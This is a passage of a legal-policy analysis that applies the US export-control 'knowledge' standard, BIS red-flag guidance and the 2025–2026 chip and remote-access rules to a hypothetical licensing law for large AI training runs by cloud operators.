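A manager who thinks that two accounts probably belong to one project, but is too busy to check, is not willfully blind, but may well "know" that they do under American export-control law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, define knowledge broadly enough to include a strong suspicion, and BIS publishes a procedure for exporters to follow when something looks wrong. Companies have worked with both the definition and the procedure for decades, although neither was written for training licenses. BIS's attempt to reword the definition in 2004 shows how much small changes in its wording can matter.

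### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge, and a compliance blog at NYU reproduces the definition. A company has knowledge of a circumstance if it has positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." Officials may infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning facts.

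Positive knowledge means actual knowledge. The definition's words about future events would be useful in a training law because, at a steady rate, the two accounts in the example together pass 10^26 FLOP only about 12 hours before the 98-day run ends. If the definition covered only existing facts, the operator could truthfully say for 97 days that no run of that size existed.

The high-probability clause goes further than willful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough by itself, and avoidance is only one kind of evidence of that awareness. The busy manager therefore has knowledge if "probably" amounts to a high probability, though the EAR do not give a percentage.

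Negligence is different because it does not depend on anybody's suspicions. If the operator's billing staff process two payments from one bank account and never notice the match, a court might call them careless even though nobody suspected anything. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of exporters' trade associations, stressed this point in a 2004 letter reproduced in BIS's *Record of Comments*. The high-probability formula comes from the 1988 amendments to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, and the coalition cited a congressional report from that year to show that mere negligence does not satisfy it.

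Until 1988 the bribery law used the phrase "reason to know," which the new formula replaced. The EAR adopted the formula but also list "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "knowledge." In other laws "reason to know" usually sets an objective test, so a drafter who copied the phrase from an export rule without its definition could create a much wider standard.

It is also unclear when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against the company Amplifier Research, noted that the definition does not settle whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, complained to BIS in 2004 that a firm has to act as if it were one person, although its customer data may be spread among thousands of employees in 90 or more countries. A cloud operator has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.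 Its contracts team may see the same signature on two orders while its network team sees two clusters exchanging data, and neither observation means much without the other.

### Violations that require no knowledge

An exporter can violate the EAR without knowing it. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), which allowed civil penalties under strict liability. Ginsburg wrote for the court that the airline had "unwittingly violated" the export law in 1985 in connection with a shipment of three American-made signal generators. Shipping a product to a country without the required license is a violation even if the exporter made an honest mistake.

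A more recent case, involving FedEx, is closer to a cloud operator's position, since parcel carriers and cloud operators both serve many customers and usually do not see what those customers are shipping or running. The EAR forbid anyone to cause, aid, abet, permit or approve a prohibited act, and the provision does not mention a state of mind. FedEx argued that courts had for decades understood "aid" and "abet" to require a guilty mind, and that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority by applying strict liability. According to JD Supra, the appeals court rejected the argument based on the statute's text, earlier decisions, and deference to the executive branch on national security. The Supreme Court did require conscious participation in the wrong in the Twitter case, but it was interpreting a different statute.

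Knowledge still matters in the EAR for two reasons. First, some license requirements depend on what the exporter knows. For example, an otherwise unrestricted item needs a license if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Without that knowledge, no license is needed, so there is no violation to be strictly liable for. Second, the EAR make it a separate violation to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

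A training law could take either approach. If it forbids operators to host a run that they know is unlicensed, the operator in the example breaches it only if it has knowledge. If the law instead forbids developers to train without a license and adds an aiding clause like the one in the FedEx case, the operator could be liable for both accounts, even though forged papers fooled it. If drafters copy the aiding clause from the EAR, prosecutors may therefore never need the law's definition of knowledge, however carefully it was written.

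### The six steps

BIS sets out its procedure in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to Part 732 of the EAR. An exporter begins by looking for red flags, such as a small bakery's order for several sophisticated lasers or a request for 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts.

If there is a red flag, the second step is to inquire about the use, the user or the destination. If there is none, the exporter can rely on the customer's representations, and BIS states that it has no affirmative duty to "go behind" them unless the EAR expressly require it. An operator following this procedure could therefore accept orders from two companies with ordinary-looking papers and ask nothing more. If a clerk then noticed that the same bank account was paying both bills, the operator would have to find out why.

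This limit keeps the burden on exporters manageable, but it makes their duty depend on what they happen to learn. BIS refers to red flags in the information that "comes to your firm." As with a reason-to-know rule, an operator that asks fewer questions has fewer duties, unless a know-your-customer law expressly requires it to ask.

The third step is "Do not self-blind." A company must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for instance by instructing its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss what they will do with the product. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. An operator that told its account managers never to ask about training would be self-blinding. It is harder to say whether an operator self-blinds if it leaves the ownership question off a new order form, because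 it would not otherwise have received that information.

In the fourth step, BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and tells firms to set up procedures for passing such knowledge to responsible senior officials. Failing to do so may itself count as self-blinding. This partly addresses the separation between contracts and network teams, because an operator that gives its engineers nobody to report to would have difficulty claiming that its managers did not know.

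The exporter then reevaluates everything it has learned. If it can explain or justify the red flag, it may proceed. If it can't and proceeds anyway, it runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'" that would make the transaction a violation, but it is not presumed guilty. For example, if the two customers refuse to say why they share a bank account, they may still belong to one owner who is training two separate, lawful models. To prove knowledge, officials would have to show that the operator was aware of a high probability that the accounts served one training run. The refusal would help them show this, especially if an employee had written down a suspicion and a manager had then renewed the contract.

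An exporter that still has reasons for concern should, as the last step, either refrain from the transaction or submit all the relevant information to BIS and wait. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), anyone who makes a statement to BIS must report in writing any later change in a material fact or intention. An operator that told BIS in March that two customers were unrelated would have to report it in writing if it learned in April that they were related.

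According to the supplement, its guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. Yet the second step refers to "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances." It seems that skipping the inquiry is not itself a violation but gives officials evidence for a charge that depends on knowledge. It would be better for a training law to state explicitly whether there is a duty to inquire.

### The 2004 proposal

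On October 13, 2004, the agency proposed to rewrite both the definition and the guidance. The document, BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), would have made these changes:

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Required probability | High | More likely than not |
| Whose judgment counts | The company's own | The company's own, or that of a reasonable person in its situation |
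| Evidence of awareness | Conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts | The same, among other things |
| Facts disregarded | Facts "known to a person" | Facts |
| Effect of a self-blinding policy | Usually a heavier penalty | Evidence of knowledge or reason to know |
| Number of listed red flags | 12 | 23 |

BIS argued that people understand "more likely than not" better than "high probability," and that the new phrase was "not a change from current policy and practice." It presented the removal of "known to a person" as an editorial fix, because a definition of knowledge should not contain the word "known." The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, thought the deletion would extend "conscious disregard" to facts that nobody at the company knew.

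The new guidance added that an inquiry had to be reasonable for a party in the exporter's circumstances, so a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment might have to inquire further than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. An operator whose engineers spend weeks setting up a 15,000-chip cluster resembles the manufacturer. BIS also gave an example of a red flag with an innocent explanation, in which a customer suddenly changes its delivery instructions and the exporter learns that a fire has damaged the original site.

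Several of the added red flags were less helpful. One covered customers known or suspected to have dealings with countries under a US embargo, but the commenters pointed out that many large companies in Canada and Europe traded with such countries lawfully. Another covered customers that spelled their names differently on different shipments, which happens when people transliterate names from Arabic or Chinese. Michael Deal, a lawyer in Tennessee, added that buyers often refuse to discuss how they will use a product because that is a trade secret. AI developers have the same reason to be vague about a training run.

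BIS also proposed a safe harbor to protect exporters from liability. Before going ahead with a transaction, an exporter would first comply with the ordinary license requirements and check its customers against government lists of restricted parties, then identify and resolve any red flags and send BIS a written report of what it had found and done. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree that the exporter had resolved the red flags, disagree and ask for more information, issue a notice that the transaction needed a license, or say that it needed more time. The exporter could not treat a lack of reply as consent, but it could telephone BIS after a stated date and would be protected if BIS said it would not be replying.

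The protection was narrower than its name suggests, because it applied only to knowledge that BIS would otherwise attribute to the exporter on the grounds that a reasonable person would have drawn the conclusion. An exporter that was actually aware that a violation was more likely than not got no protection, even if BIS had agreed with its report. The industry coalition compared this to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they don't need the money. The comparison is a little unfair, since a government should not promise immunity to a company that believes its customer is lying. But an honest exporter with a real doubt would have had the most use for an official answer, and it could not be sure of the protection.

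Exporters also objected to the delay. They could not apply for a license while a report was pending, and several commenters said they would rather apply for one in the first place. At a public meeting in March 2005, a consultant named Maarten Sengers said that a safe harbor already existed and was called "get a license." The timing would be worse for a cloud operator. If it noticed the shared bank account on day 10 of the run and reported it at once, a reply after 45 days would arrive on day 55, with more than half of the computation finished. The proposal assumed that the exporter would report before the transaction. A bar association for customs and trade lawyers noted that the proposal did not deal with red flags that appeared once exports were under way, which is when a cloud operator is likely to find much of its evidence.

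The commenters proposed some fixes that a training law could adopt. The industry coalition suggested giving BIS about 20 days to respond, after which silence would count as no objection. It also wanted BIS to publish the name of any customer it warned an exporter about, so that an exporter who asked would not lose the sale to a competitor who had not. Sun and other computer companies proposed automatically protecting sales of low-risk goods, without requiring a report, if the seller had checked the buyer against the government's lists. The equivalent for cloud operators would be to exempt rentals far too small to matter, so officials could focus on the few customers with thousands of chips.

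### What became of it

BIS withdrew the whole proposal in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), dated October 18. It had received 18 comments, nine of them from associations with multiple members. The most common opinion about the definition was that the revisions changed its substance rather than clarifying it. Several commenters predicted that few firms, if any, would use the safe harbor. BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. Export Law Blog (2006) wrote the same day that the abandoned rule would have expanded the knowledge standard.

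BIS has since achieved part of what it wanted without changing the definition. By January 2026 its list had 29 red flags (one of them suspended), including one about companies that help customers train AI models. It has also applied the existing definition more aggressively. In July 2025, BIS and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design tools over sales to China. The exporter pleaded guilty in the criminal part. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) reports that the BIS part rested on what the company had "reason to know," including its awareness of a high probability, and not only on actual knowledge, and calls this an escalation. Because the case settled, no court tested BIS's reading. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) reports that the agency's May 2025 guidance on advanced chips and data centers relies on the same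 words. eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, from another part of the Commerce Department's regulations, also defines "knowingly" in almost identical terms.

### Whether the new wording would have changed anything

On a plain reading, "more likely than not" is a lower standard than "high probability", although BIS claimed that they meant the same thing. David Kirby, who ran a small company in Texas and supported most of the proposal, told BIS that ordinary people would take the first phrase to mean 51% or more and the second to mean perhaps 80% to 100%. By his figures, an operator that put the chance of a link at 60% would have had knowledge under the proposal but not under the existing rule.

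Other commenters relied on court decisions. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004) summarizes the complaint of a government office that speaks for small businesses. The office's full letter cites bankruptcy cases in which judges matched "more likely than not" with the ordinary civil standard of proof and "high probability" with the stricter clear-and-convincing standard. These cases are not quite on point, because they concern how much evidence a judge needs, whereas the EAR definition concerns how likely the exporter thought something was. For example, BIS might have to prove to the ordinary civil standard that an exporter was aware of a high probability. Still, the cases show that lawyers would have read "more likely than not" as a lower threshold, whatever BIS intended.

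BIS's better argument was that, in its experience, a business that finds facts suggesting a violation either applies for a license or gives up the sale, without working out whether the probability is 55% or 85%. That may well be true of careful exporters, although BIS offered no data. But if companies act on any suspicious fact, a 10% threshold would also change nothing, and there would be no reason to prefer one phrase to another. The American Bar Association's international law section suggested another explanation: companies stop at about 50% today to stay well clear of the legal limit. If BIS lowered the limit to 50%, they might start refusing sales on any evidence at all.

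The safe harbor is further evidence against BIS's position. It was meant to protect exporters from knowledge attributed to them through the reasonable-person standard, and they would not have needed this protection if the standard had added nothing to their liability. Unlike the existing definition, the proposal would have attributed knowledge to a company that had never suspected anything. Patton Boggs, a law firm writing for the software company Computer Associates, argued that the proposal seemed to reduce the knowledge requirement to negligence. This is a slight overstatement, because the reasonable person in the proposed text would have considered the facts and circumstances in the party's situation, which do not clearly include facts that the company could have discovered by asking.

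So the new wording would probably have made little difference to an exporter that already turned away doubtful orders, but a large difference to one that BIS later accused. A cloud operator would probably care more about the exact threshold than the exporters BIS had in mind did. Refusing both customers in the example would cost it about $141 million in revenue, so it has good reason to ask its lawyers exactly how much suspicion the rule allows.

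### Two definitions for a training license

A training law based on the existing EAR wording could define knowledge as follows:

Under the high-probability version, an operator knows a fact about a training run if it is aware that the fact is true or has a high probability of being or becoming true. A court may infer this awareness if the operator consciously disregarded information it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

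A version based on the 2004 proposal would read:

> Under the *reasonable-operator version*, an operator knows a fact about a training run if it is aware that the fact is, or will become, more likely true than not. It also knows the fact if a reasonable operator with the same information would have reached that conclusion.

The table applies both of them to the link between the two accounts, on the assumptions that one developer really is behind the accounts and that 60% is not a "high" probability.

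| What happened at the operator | High-probability version | Reasonable-operator version |
|---|---|---|
| The manager thought a link 90% likely and did not ask | Knew | Knew |
| The manager thought a link 60% likely and did not ask | Did not know | Knew |
| The manager claims to have thought a link 60% likely, but told staff not to compare ownership records | Probably knew, because a court could infer a stronger suspicion from the instruction | Knew |
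| The contracts team saw one signature on both orders, the network team saw the clusters exchanging data constantly, and nobody put the two together | Did not know, unless the operator kept the teams apart on purpose | Knew, if a reasonable operator would have put them together |
| The manager saw both of those facts and sincerely took them for a coincidence | Did not know, if the court believes the manager | Probably knew |
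| The manager asked, received convincing forgeries and checked them against a government register | Did not know | Did not know |

The versions give different results for the 60% manager because their probability thresholds differ, and for the separated teams and the trusting manager because only one version uses a reasonable-operator standard. BIS proposed both changes together, but a legislature could adopt one without the other. It could accept "more likely than not" and still require that somebody at the operator actually held that belief. That rule would cover the 60% manager but not an operator whose staff were honest but slow.

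Both versions need a rule for combining the four facts that make the run unlicensed. An operator might be certain that its customers are training a model and 75% sure of each of the other three facts. If those three are independent, it is about 42% sure that all four are true. Under the second version, it would know each fact without believing that a violation was more likely than not. The statute should therefore specify whether the test applies to each fact or to all four together.

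The drafter must also decide what happens if the operator's suspicion turns out to be wrong. Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* (2017) describes a sanctions case in which an exporter could be liable for having reason to know that its goods would end up in Iran, even if the Treasury could not show that they had arrived. The court still required the Treasury to explain its penalty properly. By the same logic, an operator could be liable for hosting a run that it expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP, even if low utilization kept the final total at 9.8 × 10^25. This seems harsh if the developer has done nothing unlawful, and a training law could avoid it by making the operator liable only if the run actually needed a license.

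Neither definition requires the operator to ask its customers anything. A separate clause could do so: "An operator that becomes aware of a listed red flag must make reasonable inquiries before it continues to provide computing power." If the list included a shared signature on two large orders, the 60% manager who had seen it and done nothing would breach this clause under either definition. So would the operator with the separated teams, if what its contracts team saw counts as the operator's own awareness. The prosecutor would have to prove only that an employee had seen the shared signature and that nobody had asked about it, not how likely anybody thought a link was.

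## How American rules apply that test to data centers

The existing American law closest to a training license is the set of rules and guidance that BIS has issued since January 2025. These apply the EAR's definition of knowledge to data centers and to the companies that sell them chips. They also depart from BIS's position, held since 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Computing power as a service

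In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to businesses that let customers store data or run programs on their machines. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion the following January. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), the opinion treated computational capacity as a service, so providing it was not by itself an export and the EAR did not apply. The user, not the provider, was responsible for compliance. Kelley Drye's *Exporting into the Cloud* notes that the opinion also addressed whether a provider must ask about a customer's nationality. If the service was outside the EAR, the provider had no reason under the EAR to ask.

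BIS (2014) reaffirmed its position when asked about online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explained that the position holds because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The exemption applied only if foreign users could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

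Under this approach, the definition of knowledge hardly mattered to an operator, because there was usually no violation to know about. Even if an operator in Malaysia was certain that a Chinese company was using H100s it could not have bought without a license, the rental alone would not have breached the EAR. The approach was sensible when customers rented machines to store payroll files. It works badly for training, because the customer wants the finished model and has no use for the chips afterward, so a ban on selling it chips achieves little if it can rent them for three months.

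### Red flag 28

In its last days, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide license requirement for exports of advanced chips and another for exports of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the weights requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private.

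The rule also added red flag 28 to the list that accompanies BIS's six-step procedure. This flag applies when an operator will provide computing power to help train a model in the controlled category for a customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside a list of approved countries. BIS was worried that the customer would then export the weights without a required license, and that the operator would have aided and abetted the violation. The operator should therefore ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to do so.

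Red flag 28 resembled a training license in that it addressed operators directly and depended on the size of the training run. But the license was for exporting the finished model, not for training it, so a customer that trained a model with 10^27 operations and kept it on a server in Virginia had not exported anything.

The flag was also of little use for detection, because it depended on the operator already knowing how large the run was. In the running example, each account performs about 5.0 × 10^25 operations, and the model exceeds 10^26 only if the two accounts serve one run. An operator that had not connected them would have seen no red flag, and so had no reason to look for the connection. A better flag would be something the operator can observe at the start, such as two identical orders in the same week.

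BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but red flag 28 was still on the official list in January 2026. That November, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule and abolished the category of controlled model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The same regulation amends Part 732 of the EAR, which contains the list of red flags. Even if red flag 28 remains there, it has no effect, because it applies only to models in the abolished category.

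### The May 2025 policy statement

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a license for otherwise unrestricted activities if they contribute to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not declare that renting out computing power was an export.

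The statement concerns AI training for parties headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China). A company may need a license to export advanced chips to a foreign operator if it knows that the operator will use them for such training. An operator that already has the chips may need a license before using them for this purpose. The statement also covers Americans who provide support or perform a contract knowing that their work may assist the training, so an engineer could need a license without exporting anything.

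This applies only if the person also knows that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That is much harder to know than where a customer has its headquarters. A general-purpose model can help with chemistry homework or sort intercepted messages, and the customer may not have decided how to use it when training begins. Even if knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, many operators could truthfully say they lacked it.

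BIS can avoid this problem by putting a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, for training models that could support such uses. It warned that it might do so "even where no violation of the EAR occurs." An operator that needs new chips every few years may fear this more than a fine. A licensing authority with a similar power could act against an operator without proving what its managers believed. However, the power would also threaten operators that made honest mistakes, so a statute should at least let them explain themselves and ask for removal.

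### Eleven red flags and ten megawatts

BIS published a companion document on the same day, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with eleven new red flags. It wrote them mainly for companies that sell or ship chips, so the cloud operator appears in them as a customer the seller should be wary of. The table groups all eleven by what the seller would notice.

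| Subject | What should make the seller suspicious |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received some but has received many more since |
| Address and public presence | A home address for a quantity too large for personal use; little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between versions of the website; an address at or near that of a party on a US restricted list; a virtual office, law office or shipping company as the end user's premises; a purchaser in a country that requires a license |
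| Missing information | The seller cannot learn where the chips will go or where the customer or its parent has its headquarters |
| Line of business | The recipient is, for example, a mail center or freight forwarder with no apparent need for so many chips |
| Data center | The facility cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the servers |
| Cloud users | The operator does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

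The first two flags cover nearly the whole industry. They reasonably focus on companies that started buying these chips after the United States began restricting them in October 2022, but every company founded since then shows the first flag, and most older companies that have expanded into AI show the second. The power and cooling flag is more informative, because a customer that orders servers its building cannot run will probably send them elsewhere.

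The flag about cloud users is the hardest for an operator to rule out, because to confirm that no user is headquartered in China, it must know where every user is headquartered, including those who only host a website. Elsewhere in the guidance, BIS suggests that sellers ask operators for a narrower promise that they are not providing advanced chips for training on behalf of parties headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, and for a promise to pass the requirements of the EAR on to their own customers. A seller may treat a refusal to sign as a red flag. A chip seller can therefore make an operator question its customers, even though the guidance does not order the operator to.

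BIS also recommended closer scrutiny of data centers with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, 10 megawatts is enough for about 7,100 of them. The two clusters in the running example would need about 42 megawatts. Power capacity is a practical measure because an inspector can check transformers and electricity contracts without examining anyone's code. But an inspector can't tell from it how the operator divides that capacity among customers. A 40-megawatt data center might have 500 small customers and no large ones.

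### Remote users of licensed chips

BIS made know-your-customer checks a license condition in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule relaxed controls on exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed that it would deny license applications for these exports, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers.

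The data center receiving the chips must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is located in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter's application must describe the data center's customer checks and commit the data center to managing and limiting its cloud services, including AI training.

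These are conditions for favorable treatment of one kind of export, so they don't bind an operator that buys no such chips. Still, they address a weakness in BIS's usual procedure, under which a company that asks fewer questions has fewer red flags to investigate. Before it receives the chips, the operator has to show how it will question its customers. A training law could similarly require operators to set up customer checks before they install a large cluster, when the regulator has the most leverage over them.

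On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a license requirement dating from November 2023 still applies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or with its ultimate parent there, even if the company itself is somewhere else. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another section of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters were unsure whether the requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners.

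In the guidance, BIS also assured "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had, as long as their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the phrase. An operator that had doubts about a customer but had never asked could not be sure that it qualified.

In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy advanced chips, but it could generally rent the same chips from a nearby data center without one.

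### Section 744.24

BIS closed much of this gap in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on November 19, while BIS collects comments on it. Unusually, the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for all AI.)

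The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster report that an amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the EAR's measure of chip power, is peak trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. BIS will consider license applications case by case.

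This rule depends on far simpler facts than the May 2025 policy statement does. For it to apply, the exporter only has to know where the data center's customer has its headquarters and roughly how many chips the customer will use. The exporter does not have to know that anyone will train a model or that an army will use it. The rule applies equally to a Chinese company that only runs a finished chatbot and one that trains a new model.

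The rule does not treat renting as an export, and Wiley describes it as narrowing BIS's earlier position without entirely reversing it. But it comes close, because it covers later changes in use. Suppose a data center in Norway has used its chips for two years to serve Norwegian companies and then signs up a large Chinese customer. If the new customer takes it over the threshold, the data center needs a license, although no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company that now has the chips was involved in the original export.

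Several provisions make the rule harder to evade. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool computing power, shift work among themselves and keep copies of the same data. Indirect access also counts, so renting through a reseller does not avoid the rule. The EAR usually exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption does not apply here.

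It is less clear whether the rule combines the computing power of separate customers. Suppose that two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from one data center, so that only their combined total exceeds the threshold. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects companies should consider commenting on. If BIS counts all such customers together, splitting a project between two Chinese front companies would not avoid the threshold, and nobody would have to prove that the two are connected.

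The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception brings back some of the difficulty that the rest of the rule avoids, because the operator would need some way of noticing if a social media company rented 5,000 chips for recommendations and later used half of them to train a language model.

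The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers," including on indirect ownership. An operator that accepted a customer's description of its ownership without checking it, as BIS's usual procedure allows when there is no red flag, would now take a considerable risk.

A separate part of the rule requires a license for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports certain information.

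Data centers that already provided more than the threshold amount to Chinese or other covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." The deadline has caused some argument because, according to Wiley, export controls did not previously bar this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable. An operator accused over past rentals would no doubt cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, less than a month before the license deadline, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the threshold.

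### Converting TPP into training

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The number of chips at the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40% utilization, over a year of 31,536,000 seconds, these chips perform

758 × (989.5 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the hypothetical licensing law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach that threshold, again at 40% utilization.

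| Cluster | H100s | TPP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in section 744.24 | 758 | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| Data center with 10 megawatts | about 7,100 | 112 million | 1.1 years |
| One account in the running example | 15,000 | 237 million | 195 days |
| Both accounts | 30,000 | 475 million | 97.5 days |

BIS's new threshold is low by the standards of its recent rules. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP of computing power a year to each recipient, under an exception for amounts that did not present significant risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one limited chip shipments and the new one concerns remote use by companies from countries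 the United States distrusts.

TPP measures how fast a cluster can compute, whereas FLOP, as used in licensing proposals, counts how much computation it has done. A customer with 757 H100s stays below the BIS threshold however long it runs them, but would pass 10^26 FLOP in its eleventh year. A customer with 15,000 H100s is at almost 20 times the BIS threshold from the start, but performs only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in its first hour. TPP is more convenient for an operator, who can calculate it from the order form before the customer has run anything, while total FLOP depends on utilization and on when the customer stops.

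### What a training license could borrow

Suppose the two companies in the running example are subsidiaries of one parent in Shenzhen, the operator's data center is in Malaysia, and each account is far above 12,000,000 TPP. If the operator knows who the parent is, it needs a license to serve either account, whether or not the accounts are used for the same training run and whether or not anyone is training a model. If the parent were instead in Ohio and the data center in Virginia, with chips that had never left the United States, section 744.24 does not appear to apply to the same training run. The rule refers to data centers "wherever located," but it still requires an export or a transfer abroad, and it does not cover a customer whose owners are in Ohio.

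A training license could not rely on either of these limits, because it would have to cover domestic chips and customers of every nationality. A legislature would therefore need to regulate the rental itself, as the California bill would have done. The license would also lack the most convenient feature of the BIS rules, which is that a customer's headquarters are usually a matter of record and seldom change during a contract. Operators have no record to check for whether two customers are training the same model.

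The change in BIS's approach between 2025 and 2026 is still a useful precedent. The test in the policy statement depended on what a model was for, which operators could rarely know, while the test in the November rule depends on headquarters and chips. A drafter could similarly forbid operators to rent more than a stated amount of linked computing power to anyone who has not produced a training license or signed a declaration that it does not need one. The operator would then have to ask for a document instead of judging whether a customer seemed suspicious. If the operator had no document on file, the prosecutor would not need to show what anybody believed.

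Such a rule would inconvenience some legitimate customers, including companies that only run finished models. BIS can accept that inconvenience because its rule affects only customers from a small group of countries. A rule that covers everyone would need a much higher threshold than 758 chips, perhaps several thousand. It also would not expose the two front companies in Ohio, since each could sign a plausible declaration that its own run was only half the size that requires a license, so the operator would still need red flags to connect them.

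The provision on changes in use carries over more easily. A customer might rent 15,000 chips to run a chatbot and start training a new model on them six months later. If the operator's duty applied only when it signed the contract, the customer's declaration would be true but would not disclose the training. The 90-day period for existing services would need more care. A 98-day training run that began nine days before a licensing law took effect would finish within that period, so a legislature that copied it should exclude runs already under way or require their developers to apply immediately.

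## Official notices that settle what the operator knows

An operator may have no way to tell that two of its customers are training one model, but the government might know. An employee of one customer may have reported it, or an intelligence agency may have intercepted messages between the two. If officials wrote to the operator about it, the operator could no longer claim ignorance. American export law already provides for such letters, called "is informed" notices, in which BIS tells a company that a specified transaction, customer or use needs a license.

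### How a notice creates a license requirement

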